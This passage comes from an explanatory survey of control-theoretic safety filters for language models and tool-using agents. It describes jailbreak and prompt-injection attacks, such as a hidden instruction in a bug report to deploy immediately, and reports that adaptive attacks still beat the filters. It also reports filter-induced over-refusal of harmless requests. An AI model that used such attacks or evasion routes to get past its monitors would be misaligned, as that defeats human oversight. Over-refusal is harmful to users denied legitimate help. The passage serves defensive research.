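| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each reached the goal in fewer than 24% of runs. All three date from 2025 or earlier, and none had been trained on the track, while ReGuard had 400,000 training steps there. The comparison shows that a small model can learn this task well, but it doesn't show how newer models would do. The obstacles were also in the same two places throughout, so the result may not hold on another track.

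More worryingly, ReGuard's monitor missed many failures. The researchers compared its predictions with what happened when the car took a proposed action and ReGuard's fallback then took over the driving. The monitor correctly predicted 99% of the safe outcomes but only 56% of the failures. It would have let the action through in the other 44% of failures. Pandya and colleagues explain that ReGuard overestimates how well its fallback can recover. The designer could require a higher score before the filter passes an action, but the filter would then intervene more often.

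### When refusing is not safe

A chatbot that refuses to answer usually leaves the world unchanged, but a car that receives no steering command keeps moving. Suppose the car has a turning radius of 12 m and is heading straight for the edge of the track. It needs 12 m to turn parallel to the edge, so from 10 m away it will leave the track whether the model orders the sharpest possible turn or refuses to steer.

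A filter also has to detect danger early enough. The car covers 5 m between decisions, so a monitor that checks only the next step would raise the alarm 5 m from the edge. Between 12 m and 5 m from the edge, the car is already certain to leave the track, but the monitor would not yet have raised the alarm.

Pandya and colleagues built such a monitor using the method of LlamaGuard, a guardrail that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They trained it to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, then tested it and ReGuard separately as safeguards for three Llama models of different sizes. The LlamaGuard version had the lowest failure rate, but only because a refusal ended the simulation before the crash. It did not help the models reach the goal more often than without it. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although the researchers trained it only once, without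 adapting it to each one.

They then paired the LlamaGuard monitor with fallbacks, including the model that had learned to copy the network that had access to the true state. That model had performed better than ReGuard when it drove from the start, but as a fallback it barely raised the success rate, because recovery was often impossible by the time the monitor switched to it. ReGuard trains its monitor and fallback together, so the monitor can learn how much time the fallback needs.

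### Eight shopping carts

In the second task, an agent has to bring a cart of up to ten items under a budget of $50. It can remove at most five items before the order goes to checkout, so it again cannot solve the task by doing nothing. For this task, one can write down the safe set by hand. With k removals left, the cart is safe exactly when its total without the k most expensive items is within the budget.

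A cart holds items priced at $30, $20, $15, $10, $8, $7 and $5, for a total of $95, and the agent has two removals left. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $45, so the cart is safe. Removing the $7 item first lowers the total but makes failure unavoidable, because the best second removal, the $30 item, still leaves $58.

ReGuard finished within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Llama models with one and eight billion parameters finished within it for five each, and one with three billion for four. With only eight carts, the difference between seven and five is too small to say much about which system is better. But the results show that a general model may already handle a familiar task as well as a special filter, which here took 150 hours to train.

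### Advice that a driver may ignore

In the third task, ReGuard gives the driver a sentence of advice instead of steering the car. The advice is the controllable input, and the driver's reaction is the uncontrollable one. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plays either an ordinary driver with no special instructions or a stubborn driver who follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise chooses a different direction from the one suggested.

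Pandya and colleagues told the adviser the correct steering action and, for the stubborn driver, how the driver would react. The test therefore measures how well ReGuard persuades a driver, not whether it can find the right action. The program adds ReGuard's safety scores to the original model's scores for each token to keep its sentences readable.

ReGuard spoke either at every step or only when its monitor judged the driver's intended action unsafe. The first two rows compare it with the original one-billion-parameter model as adviser, and the last two with a driver who receives no advice:

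| Driver and timing of advice | Safe arrivals in the comparison | Safe arrivals with ReGuard | Failures with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at every step | 82.4% | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| Stubborn, at every step | 42.9% | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary, only when needed | 44.9% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Stubborn, only when needed | 26.4% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

Even when it had the right answer, ReGuard got the stubborn driver to the goal in no more than about half of the runs. When it was supposed to advise this driver only as needed, it still spoke at 72% of the steps. The safety objective does not penalize unnecessary alarms, and a real driver who heard so many might stop listening.

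A worst-case guarantee would need a limit on how the driver can react. If the driver may steer in any direction after any sentence, advice has no effect on the safe set, which contains only the states from which every choice of steering is safe. A narrower model of the driver helps only if it is accurate. For example, one driver might follow only urgent warnings, while another does the opposite when someone shouts. An adviser that can't tell which of them is at the wheel must choose its words without knowing how the driver will react, just as the agent on the ledge must lean before it feels the gust.

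## A language model's own internal state

ReGuard judged a language model by what happened to a car or a shopping cart. Other researchers want to keep the model's own replies out of a failure set, such as offensive text. To do that, they must first define a language model's state.

The string of tokens so far is an exact state, because nothing else affects the model's probabilities for the next token. But a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 128,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁵¹⁰⁷, strings of length 1,000, whereas the shield for the water tank had only 602 states to consider. So no program can list the permitted actions for every string, or work backwards from all the strings that count as failures.

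Another choice is the model's activations, the numbers the network calculates between its input and its output. The model keeps some of these for every earlier token in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. The cache also determines what can come next, but it grows with every token, so many methods use only the activations of the latest token at one layer. This hidden state is a fixed-length list of a few thousand numbers. It is only a summary, and the later layers still read the cache, so two conversations with the same hidden state may continue differently.

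A third option is to reduce the whole conversation to a short list of numbers or a single score. This is easier to analyse but discards even more information.

### The same token on both sides

In the corridor, the agent clearly controls its steps and not the wind. For a language model, which inputs can be controlled depends on who is trying to control it. A prompt designer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. A defender with access to the network can change its activations while the model writes. An operator may only be able to refuse the model's calls to software tools.

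| Input | Prompt designer | Defender who adjusts activations | Operator who can only refuse tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | controllable | uncontrollable | uncontrollable |
| User's message | uncontrollable | uncontrollable | uncontrollable |
| Retrieved text | uncontrollable | uncontrollable | uncontrollable once the search has run |
| Tool output | uncontrollable | uncontrollable | uncontrollable once the call has run |
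| The model's own tokens | uncontrollable | controllable, within limits | controllable only if they form a tool call |
| Sampling noise | uncontrollable | uncontrollable | uncontrollable |

Sampling noise is the randomness in picking the next token. Whoever runs the model can remove it by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Suppose the model writes the token "delete" at the start of a call that would erase a file. The prompt designer can make this less likely but cannot stop it once the model is running. The defender can shift the activations until another token is more likely, and the operator can refuse the call. If the model writes "delete" in a poem, there is no call for the operator to refuse. If the token is in the user's message, none of the three chose it, and if it is in the system prompt, only the designer did.

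Researchers have built methods from several of these standpoints. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) takes the prompt designer's standpoint. It treats the model and the user's message as given, scores each reply for safety and quality, and rewrites the system prompt until a reply scores high enough. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and distinguishes control through prompts, edits to the model's parameters, and changes to its activations.

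The user can also be a controller, one who chooses the message but cannot change what the developer has set up. A proof that a model is controllable is therefore reassuring if the controller is the model's designer, but it is evidence of a vulnerability if the controller is an attacker.

### Early attempts to define control

In early 2023, a company restricted access to a chatbot after users had steered it into disturbing replies. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could steer such a bot into any state with prompts. They grouped sentences that express the same thing and called each group a meaning. They called a bot controllable if a user can bring it to any chosen meaning almost certainly. They argued that chatbots are controllable in this sense, given assumptions about how well the model is trained. An adversary could then steer a bot to any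 meaning, but the designer could also change how it samples tokens so that it turns away from undesirable regions before reaching them, as a robot avoids obstacles.

The argument covers only meaningful sentences. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, objected that this restriction makes the results hard to use, because real inputs may be gibberish. They took the full token string as the state and let a controller write some of it:

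x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if the controller supplies a token u(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, if it does not, where the model picks x′

Here the plus sign means adding a token to the end of the string. Part of the string is an imposed text x₀ that the controller has to accept, such as a passage from Wikipedia. The controller may put up to k tokens of its own in front of it. The reachable set R_k(x₀) contains every output that some choice of these control tokens can produce. A model is k-ε controllable for a collection of imposed texts and desired outputs if

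Pr{ y is not in R_k(x₀) } ≤ ε

With ten control tokens and an ε of 0.05, for example, a short prompt exists for at least 95% of the pairs.

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, Llama-7B and Falcon-40B on passages from Wikipedia. A search program looked for control tokens that would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. With at most ten control tokens, it succeeded at least 97% of the time for the passage's actual next token, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that were originally most likely. Some of the tokens that were originally least likely became the most likely with four control tokens or fewer. These success rates are lower limits, because the search may have missed prompts that work. The researchers also proved an upper limit on control of a single attention head, the component that passes information between tokens.

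A low probability in ordinary use is therefore no evidence that a model cannot produce a given output. Under the definition, an output is reachable if some input leads to it. The definition includes no disturbance working against the controller. If the controller is an attacker, the reachable set corresponds to the states from which the wind could force a failure in the corridor, and a defender wants the reachable set to contain no failures.

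### Estimating control by sampling

Newer work asks what a controller can achieve over a whole conversation. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, a paper from Apple and two universities, treat any text or image model as a black box. They need no access to its activations and make no assumption about how it works. A conversation has an opening x₀, and the user's later messages u are the controls. After t turns the model has produced xₜ, and a measurement yₜ = h(xₜ) gives the property of interest, such as the length of the text or how formal it is. The reachable set is

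R(x₀, t) = { y : some sequence of messages u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ gives yₜ = y }

A model is controllable on a set of values if it can reach all of them from every opening.

To estimate the reachable set, a program holds many conversations with randomly drawn messages and records the results. It first divides the possible measurements into N bins, for instance ten ranges of formality, and ignores any bin that comes up with probability below p. The chance that m conversations all miss a bin of probability p is (1 − p)ᵐ. For N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N times this, and it should not exceed δ. This leads to the bound

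m ≥ max{ N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) }

With ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the program needs 104 conversations.

Reaching a value from every possible opening is a demanding requirement, so Cheng and colleagues also define a set of values that the model can reach from at least a fraction 1 − α of the openings. In their example, there are four openings, and the model is asked for sentences of a certain length. If it can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from exactly three openings, it is not controllable on any of these lengths in the strict sense, but all four lengths belong to the set with α = 0.25.

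The program estimates this set by drawing k openings, estimating a reachable set for each and keeping only the values that appear in all of them. A value that does not belong in the set can survive by luck, but the chance shrinks with every further opening. To keep the total error below ε with confidence 1 − δ_C, the program needs

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

openings. All the separate estimates also have to be right at the same time. If each had a confidence of 95%, all of 61 independent estimates would be right with a probability of only 4.4%, so each one needs a much higher confidence.

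Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories with a formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, an automatic reply included the measured score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. With α = 0.1 and 95% overall confidence, the test required 61 openings and 204 conversations per opening, or 12,444 conversations per model.

None of the models was fully controllable within five turns when the request contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, while SmolLM3-3B covered 57% of it. The models often overshot, becoming far too informal after being told they had been too formal. Larger models did better, but without examples even a 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random.

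A model that can produce outputs across the whole range may still not produce the one a user requests. A user who asks for 0.3 may get 0.7, and have to ask for 0.1 to get 0.3. Among the models given examples, Qwen3-4B came closest to the requests, with a median error of 0.09. Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a given length. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects of one kind, the best of four image models had a median error of 3.5 objects. Image models were even worse at controlling an object's position.

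The same calculation could in principle test safety by sorting replies into two bins, safe and unsafe. For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the test requires 368 conversations. If none of them produces an unsafe reply, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability of an unsafe reply is below 1%.

This holds only for messages drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one message in a million leads to an unsafe reply. The chance that the test includes such a message is about 1 in 2,700, but an attacker who has found one can send it every time. Bhargava's search for the rare strings that change a model's output shows how unrepresentative random messages can be. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not carry over to a new distribution of inputs, a new measurement or a new set of openings, and whoever uses the method has to choose these to fit the purpose. They suggest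 later using the method to estimate reachable sets for adversarial inputs, but a tester would then need a distribution that covers what attackers will try, which is hard to write down in advance.

### Seeing an offensive reply coming

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) describes a filter that stops failures while a language model is writing, whereas sampling can only show that the model sometimes fails. The method, BRT-Align, is named after the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will enter the failure set within a given time.

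The state z is the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20. The failure set comes from an existing classifier of offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. If c is the probability of offensiveness that it gives to the text so far, the distance from failure is

ℓ = 0.5 − c

so a text fails if the classifier considers it more likely offensive than not. The controllable input u is a list of numbers that the filter adds to the hidden state. Karnik and Bansal use greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise, and no new message arrives while the model is writing. Nothing uncontrolled is left during a reply.

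A network with two layers learns the value V(z), the lowest ℓ that will occur from here to the end of the reply. Training moves its estimate towards

(1 − γ) ℓ(zₜ) + γ min{ ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁) }

This resembles the rule for the walking robot's critic, except that no player makes a choice. V describes what the model will write if the filter does not intervene. An agent that always walked up the corridor would have a negative value of this kind in cell 0, although cell 0 is in the safe set. So even when V is negative, the filter may still be able to prevent failure. Because there is only one possible continuation, the value that Karnik and Bansal describe as a worst case is only the worst moment of that continuation.

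The filter does nothing while V is above a threshold. Otherwise, it samples many small random changes to the hidden state, each up to a fixed size, and applies the one that gives the highest V. If that value is positive and the network's estimate is right, the model will finish its reply safely without further changes. A simpler version of the method labels every token of a training reply with the classifier's score for the finished text.

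On Llama 2 7B, the filter recognised 98% of the replies that would become offensive and passed 75% of the harmless ones. Because offensive replies are much rarer than harmless ones, many of the alarms would be false. If 14% of replies are offensive, as they were for this model on one of the test sets, the filter would raise 353 alarms in 1,000 replies, 215 of them false. It gave its first correct warning after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model. The simpler version took longer to warn but passed 84% of the harmless replies.

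Karnik and Bansal then tested the corrections on prompts that had led to offensive replies. They compared BRT-Align with two earlier methods. SaP surrounds the safe hidden states with flat boundaries and pushes the model back inside them. RE-Control learns a value function and follows its slope uphill. The table gives the share of replies that were no longer offensive, and the average time to write a reply:

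| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align | Seconds per reply, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% | 1.6 / 3.0 / 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 48% | 73% | 1.7 / 5.8 / 0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% | 1.9 / 4.1 / 1.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% | 2.1 / 3.3 / 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% | 2.7 / 11.7 / 2.4 |

BRT-Align was better and faster on every model, but between 15% and 46% of its replies were still offensive. Its replies were also less relevant to the prompt. In one published example, the corrected model replaced a description of violence with a question about how it would feel to be a snowstorm. The classifier does not flag this reply, and ℓ includes no reward for a sensible answer.

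### Barriers inside the network

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer, which corrects the hidden state using barrier functions, as in the car that follows another driver. The method needs examples of safe and unsafe replies. Every token gets the same label as the whole reply, so the opening words of an unsafe reply count as unsafe even if they are only a polite phrase. Small networks learn functions b₁, …, b_K of the hidden state, which should all be zero or more on a safe example. At least one should be clearly negative on an unsafe example.

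Separate functions can stand for separate rules, such as avoiding violence and protecting privacy. BarrierSteer merges them into one:

B(z) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κ bₖ(z))

The result, B, is a smooth function slightly below the smallest barrier. With κ = 100 and two barriers at 0.03 and 0.05, B is about 0.029. If B is nonnegative, so is every barrier. But B can also be negative when every barrier is positive. With 14 barriers all at 0.02, B is −0.006, so the filter intervenes although every rule is satisfied.

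When the model produces its next hidden state zₜ and B(zₜ) is negative, the filter looks for the movement u that is closest to the model's own:

minimise |u − (zₜ − zₜ₋₁)|²

subject to ∇B(zₜ) · u ≥ −γ B(zₜ)

The corrected state is zₜ₋₁ + u. For the car, a large γ let the barrier fall faster, but here B is already negative when the filter acts, so a large γ requires a faster recovery and a stronger correction. With a single merged barrier, the solution is a short formula that adds just enough of the gradient ∇B to the model's own movement to meet the condition.

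Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on attacks from nine methods that try to make a model answer harmful requests, and tested them on harmful requests that were not in the training data. They also used an adaptive attack, which adjusts itself to the defended model and played no part in training. The third comparison is the share of harmless requests that each model refused. All figures are without and with BarrierSteer, at γ = 0.01:

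| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% / 0.0% | 70% / 53% | 28.0% / 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% / 0.8% | 74% / 20% | 20.4% / 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% / 1.3% | 72% / 2% | 41.6% / 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% / 0.7% | 62% / 25% | 27.6% / 29.4% |

The filter stopped almost all the attacks it had trained against, but the adaptive attack still succeeded in more than half of attempts on Gemma 2. Its success rate varied greatly between training runs. The walking robot's filter likewise did far worse against an adversary trained to beat it.

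BarrierSteer barely changed the models' scores on a test of general knowledge, but Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. That drop does not fit the researchers' summary that their method keeps performance close to the original. Raising γ to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on this model to 3%, but it also made the model refuse 77% of harmless requests and lowered its general knowledge score from 56% to 38%.

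The correction itself takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP in its usual setting. Tran and colleagues also trained 14 barriers on 14 kinds of harm. Without a filter, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful replies to 22.8% of prompts. That rate fell to 4.7% on average with one barrier and to 0.9% with all 14 merged. Using straight boundaries instead of curved ones raised the merged rate to 2.9%. Far more attacks succeeded when the same barriers only decided when to intervene and the filter then pushed the hidden state in a fixed direction.

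### A safe set that depends on a classifier

BRT-Align defines a failure as anything the tweet classifier scores above 0.5, whereas anyone can see whether a water tank has overflowed, and ReGuard learned from outcomes in the world. A polite reply that contains dangerous instructions may score well below 0.5 and count as safe. The same classifier labels the training data, defines the failure set and evaluates the results, so its mistakes cannot show up in the safety figures.

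Karnik and Bansal answer that their method works with any classifier, but they acknowledge that misinformation, encouragement of self-harm and deliberate attacks would need a richer definition of harm. Tran and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended property. This is a major condition, because a hidden state can satisfy every barrier while the reply is harmful. Tran and colleagues also say that the guarantee applies to hidden states and is not a strict worst-case guarantee about the text.

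A designer can allow for the difference between two classifiers by keeping a margin. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, consider a filter that needs a smooth classifier but has to satisfy another that is not smooth. If the two classifiers' scores never differ by more than 0.03, and the filter keeps a margin of 0.1 on the smooth one, it keeps a margin of at least 0.07 on the other. This margin does not cover the difference between a classifier and what people would consider harmful.

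### Tokens move in jumps

The barrier condition for the car relied on smooth motion, in which the distance to the car ahead passes through every value as it shrinks. A language model's hidden state instead jumps from one token to the next. BarrierSteer measures the barrier's slope at the point where the jump would end, but applies the correction at the point where the jump began.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let the barrier be b(z) = 1 − z², so the safe states lie between −1 and 1. The hidden state is at 0.9, and the model's next token would take it to −1.2. At −1.2, b is −0.44 and increases with z at a rate of 2.4. With γ = 1, the movement u must satisfy 2.4u ≥ 0.44, so the smallest acceptable u is about 0.18. The filter adds this to 0.9, which puts the state at 1.08, outside the safe set. With γ = 0.01, the state would have stayed safe at 0.902.

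Tran and colleagues respond that they use the smooth model for only one step at a time, to choose the direction of a correction. They do not claim that it describes a whole reply, and the filter checks the barrier again at every token. They also point out that similar approximations have worked in diffusion image generators. The low success rates of the nine attacks support the method as a practical defence. But the proof assumes that the smooth model is accurate near each step, and Tran and colleagues do not show how often this is true in a real network.

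Singh and colleagues test the assumption more directly, on a model small enough to satisfy all the conditions of their theorem. They treat the network's depth as time, so that tokens move smoothly as they pass through it, and let the filter act on the first token to influence the last. Let h be the distance of the toxicity score from its limit. An earlier filter of this type let h come arbitrarily close to zero, so Singh and colleagues add a margin ε and use the function

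V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at 0.15 and 2.40 at 0.11. The filter has to bring V down towards its value at a chosen distance, here 0.3. At h = 0.15, with the settings of the experiment, this means that h has to rise at a rate of at least 0.10. The theorem states that h never falls to ε if the motion is smooth, the filter can push as hard as it needs to, and the starting state meets certain conditions.

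In the simulation, the model had two tokens that moved on a circle, and a computer updated the filter at short intervals. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the older one. No run crossed the limit, but 1.3% broke the margin, although the theorem rules this out for smooth motion. Singh and colleagues suspect that the intervals between updates caused this, because the required correction changes very quickly near the margin, but they have not yet tested shorter intervals.

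Keeping the margin also required the new filter to push about 56 times as hard as the older one. When an adversary disturbed the filter's own input by up to 0.1, the score crossed the limit in 18% of runs with the new filter and 55% with the older one. When the disturbance could reach 0.2, those rates rose to 65% and 78%.

Singh and colleagues write that their guarantees cover the simplified model and the score, and that they make no claims about a language model in use. Real networks have separate layers instead of continuous depth, and limits on their activations could make the required correction impossible, as weak brakes did in the car example.

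### The user's next message

BRT-Align and BarrierSteer act while the model is writing a reply, but some attacks stretch over several messages. Each message looks harmless but brings the conversation a little closer to something the model should refuse, so a program that examines each message by itself can miss the attack. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) treats the conversation as the system and the user's next message as the disturbance. The state is a list of numbers that represents the conversation so far. A filter uses a learned barrier function to estimate whether the next message would push this state into the unsafe region, and blocks the message if so.

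This case is easier than the corridor because the filter reads the message before deciding whether to block it, just as the agent on the ledge feels the gust before leaning. The filter can also always block the message. If blocking leaves the state of the conversation unchanged, and the barrier and the predictions are exact, a conversation that starts in the safe region stays there. Strictly speaking, the message is now a controlled input, because the filter can refuse it even though it cannot choose its content.

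Like the sampled reachable sets, the filter's barrier is supported only for conversations similar to those used to build it. *TRACE* (2026), which compares the filter with another defence, reports that the published version learned from conversations in which four automated attack methods targeted GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. In the comparison, the filter protected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which may react differently to the same messages.

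*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) assumes a reference message for each state of the conversation and allows the adversarial user to send only messages within a fixed distance of it. A small distance might cover misspellings or a change of wording, but real users don't have to stay within it, and an attacker can exceed it, for example by changing the subject.

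## Software-release and travel-booking agents under workflow rules

A filter on a language model's hidden state has to judge whether a reply is harmful, and an attacker can search for wording that fools it. But a model that works through software tools can publish a program or book a flight only by calling a tool, and the designer can list the tools. A filter can therefore treat the model as an unknown source of proposed calls and track only what those calls do.

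Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply this idea to an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and deploys the result. In a prompt injection attack, the bug description could contain a hidden instruction to deploy immediately. The system prompt can forbid early deployment, but the model reads that rule as text, just as it reads the attacker's instruction. A classifier may miss the instruction. Access control determines whether the agent may deploy at all, but a permission usually stays valid after its first use. None of these defences records which steps have taken place or which approvals the agent has used.

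### Approvals that the agent can spend

Gu and Zhu place a filter, which they call an execution harness, between the model and its tools. The harness stores the state in a Petri net, which consists of places that hold marks and transitions that stand for actions. A mark can represent an approval, a passed test or one unit of a budget. A transition can fire only if the places it draws on hold enough marks. Firing removes those marks and adds new ones elsewhere. The state is the marking, which is the number of marks in each place.

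Suppose each approval adds one mark to a place called "approved", and each deployment removes one. Then

marks in "approved" = marks at the start + approvals − deployments

A place cannot hold a negative number of marks, so if it starts empty, the agent can never deploy more times than people have approved. A note that the release "is approved" would be a weaker safeguard, because the agent could read it twice and deploy twice.

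Other conditions should still hold after a transition checks them. For example, a deployment may require that nobody has frozen releases, so the transition checks for the mark that represents this condition and puts it back. Marks can also carry data. If an approval mark contains a digital fingerprint of the approved file, the agent cannot use it for a different file.

### Four checks before each call

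The agent's tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable inputs, since the harness can refuse them. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable. When the harness observes one of these, it fires the matching transition and updates the marks.

The harness executes a proposed call only if all of the following hold:

1. An interface can match the call to a transition that belongs to this agent.
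2. A validator accepts whatever the marks cannot express, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list.
3. The marks that the transition needs are present.
4. A supervisor permits the transition in the current state.

The injected instruction fails the third check, because the "approved" place is empty. The attacker's choice of words makes no difference.

Gu and Zhu tested this check with a script in place of a language model. The script proposed the correct steps in order, but 15% of the time it proposed a legitimate step too early. It also proposed an immediate deployment with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 50%. They ran 10,000 episodes at each setting. With no filter, or only a classifier that looked for attacks, about 15% of episodes ended in an unauthorised deployment even without injections. With the harness, there were no unauthorised deployments and the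 script completed every task, though the harness refused about 1.5 harmless proposals per episode. The absence of unauthorised deployments follows from the way the net is built. The completion rate is less informative about real agents, since a language model may give up after a refusal.

### A rollout that nobody can stop

The supervisor in the fourth check handles calls that have all their marks but can still lead to a failure. The designer lists the forbidden markings, and a program deletes them, along with every marking from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to a forbidden one. In the corridor, a state remained if some action worked against every gust. Here the harness can refuse every call, so a marking remains if uncontrollable events alone cannot cause a failure from it.

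The program also deletes markings from which the task can no longer end, as the nonblocking condition from supervisory control requires, and repeats both kinds of deletion until nothing changes. A task may end with a release, an abort or a handover to a person. The supervisor permits every call that keeps the task within the remaining markings, which makes it maximally permissive in Ramadge and Wonham's sense. The program computes these markings in advance, so the harness only looks up whether a call is permitted while the agent is running.

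Gu and Zhu used this method to examine the release process itself. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and the failure to avoid is a release that goes live during a freeze. They compared five versions of the process:

| Release process | Can the supervisor stop a started rollout from completing? | Markings reachable / kept | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, freezes never end | yes | 27 / 22 | no |
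| The same, with a step to abort a rollout | yes | 28 / 25 | no |
| The same, and freezes can end | yes | 30 / 28 | yes |
| The same | no | 30 / 24 | no |
| Two phases | no | 32 / 30 | yes |

The third version works only if the supervisor can halt a rollout that has started. In reality, the deployment infrastructure completes the rollout without further action by the agent, and the fourth version accounts for this. After the agent starts a rollout, an incident may freeze releases, and the infrastructure may then put the new software live. The supervisor cannot block either event, so every marking with a rollout under way is unsafe. Checking for a freeze before the rollout starts does not help, because the freeze may come afterwards, so a safe supervisor has to refuse every rollout.

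In the fifth version, the infrastructure first prepares the new software without making it public, and the agent then makes a separate call to publish it. If an incident occurs in between, the supervisor refuses that call until the freeze ends, or the agent aborts the rollout. Safe deployment therefore requires a step that the supervisor can refuse after the rollout has started, and a better rule for the agent cannot make up for the lack of one.

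The fourth version also unrealistically assumes that the supervisor can refuse the reviewer's approval. If reviewers decide for themselves, the agent may receive an approval it can never use. No supervisor can then both stay safe and keep the task possible to finish. The fifth version works whether or not the supervisor can refuse approvals.

### What a refusal costs

After a refusal, a language-model agent usually proposes something else, which requires another call to the model. Gu and Zhu show that the maximally permissive supervisor may cause far more refusals overall than a stricter one.

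In one example, an agent can finish its task directly or enter a room first. Inside the room, it can leave and finish, or propose an action that causes a fault. It proposes to enter with probability 0.5 and, once inside, proposes the faulty action with probability 0.99 because of a persistent injected instruction. A permissive supervisor lets the agent in, since being in the room is safe, and then refuses the faulty action each time. It makes 0.5 × 0.99/0.01 = 49.5 refusals per run on average. A stricter supervisor refuses entry and makes an average of 0.5/0.5 = 1. As the probability of the faulty proposal approaches 1, the permissive supervisor's average grows without limit, while the stricter one's stays at 1. If the agent is limited to 50 model calls, it runs out in about 31% of runs under the permissive supervisor and practically never under the stricter one.

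To find the least intrusive supervisor, a program needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action. Let J be the lowest average cost of finishing from a given state. The supervisor should refuse an otherwise permitted call if

c + J(next state) > 1 + J(current state)

where 1 is the cost of a refusal and c is the cost of an admitted call. Setting c to 0 counts only refusals, and setting it to 1 counts every model call.

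The release agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order. In Gu and Zhu's illustration, 15% of its proposals are unusable, and the rest are split evenly among the available steps. While both checks are outstanding, it therefore proposes each with probability 0.425. Once only the tests are left, it proposes them with probability 0.85, so it gets 1/0.85 − 1 = 3/17 refusals on average. But once only the scan is left, it proposes a premature deployment with probability h and the scan otherwise, so it gets h/(1 − h) refusals on average.

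A stricter supervisor can insist that the scan comes first. This has two effects:

- It adds refusals before the first check. The agent now needs 1/0.425 proposals on average instead of 1/0.85, which is 20/17 more.
- It saves refusals between the checks. Without the rule, the tests would come first in half of all runs, so the saving is ½ × ( h/(1 − h) − 3/17 ).

The two are equal when h/(1 − h) is 43/17, so h is 43/60, or about 72%. Above this threshold, requiring the scan first reduces the total. At h = 0.9, it prevents 4.4 refusals and adds 1.2. If premature requests are equally likely after either check, neither order is better. The threshold depends on the chosen probabilities, so a real agent would have a different one.

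An inaccurate estimate can lead to many extra model calls. In the room example, suppose the agent almost always proposes to enter but hardly ever proposes the faulty action. A supervisor that wrongly refuses entry then requires 100 model calls on average instead of 2. An inaccurate estimate cannot make the system unsafe, because the program only removes actions from those that the permissive supervisor allows. The calculation also assumes that a refused agent draws its next proposal from the same probabilities, whereas a real model may adapt to the refusal or abandon the task.

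### A travel agent that receives advice

The cost calculation requires the harness to hide which calls the supervisor would accept, since an agent that knew would change its proposals. Hiding them also gives an attacker less information. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, take the opposite approach and tell the agent what to do next. Their shield enforces a procedural manual, meaning a set of written instructions for carrying out a task. In their example, an agent books business trips under three rules:

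- It must check the distance before any booking.
- It must not book a flight for a trip of less than 500 km.
- It may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and there is no economy seat.

A program translates the order of steps into temporal logic, the language used for the water tank's rules. Two more operators are needed. A W B means that A holds until B happens, or throughout if B never happens. F means that something happens before the end. For one route, this gives

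¬booking W distance checked

G( short distance → G ¬flight )

F( booking confirmed )

The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not allow the agent to book travel from Toronto to Montreal. The business-class rule applies to the details of a call rather than its place in the order of calls. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions, checks this rule and can suggest a permitted value.

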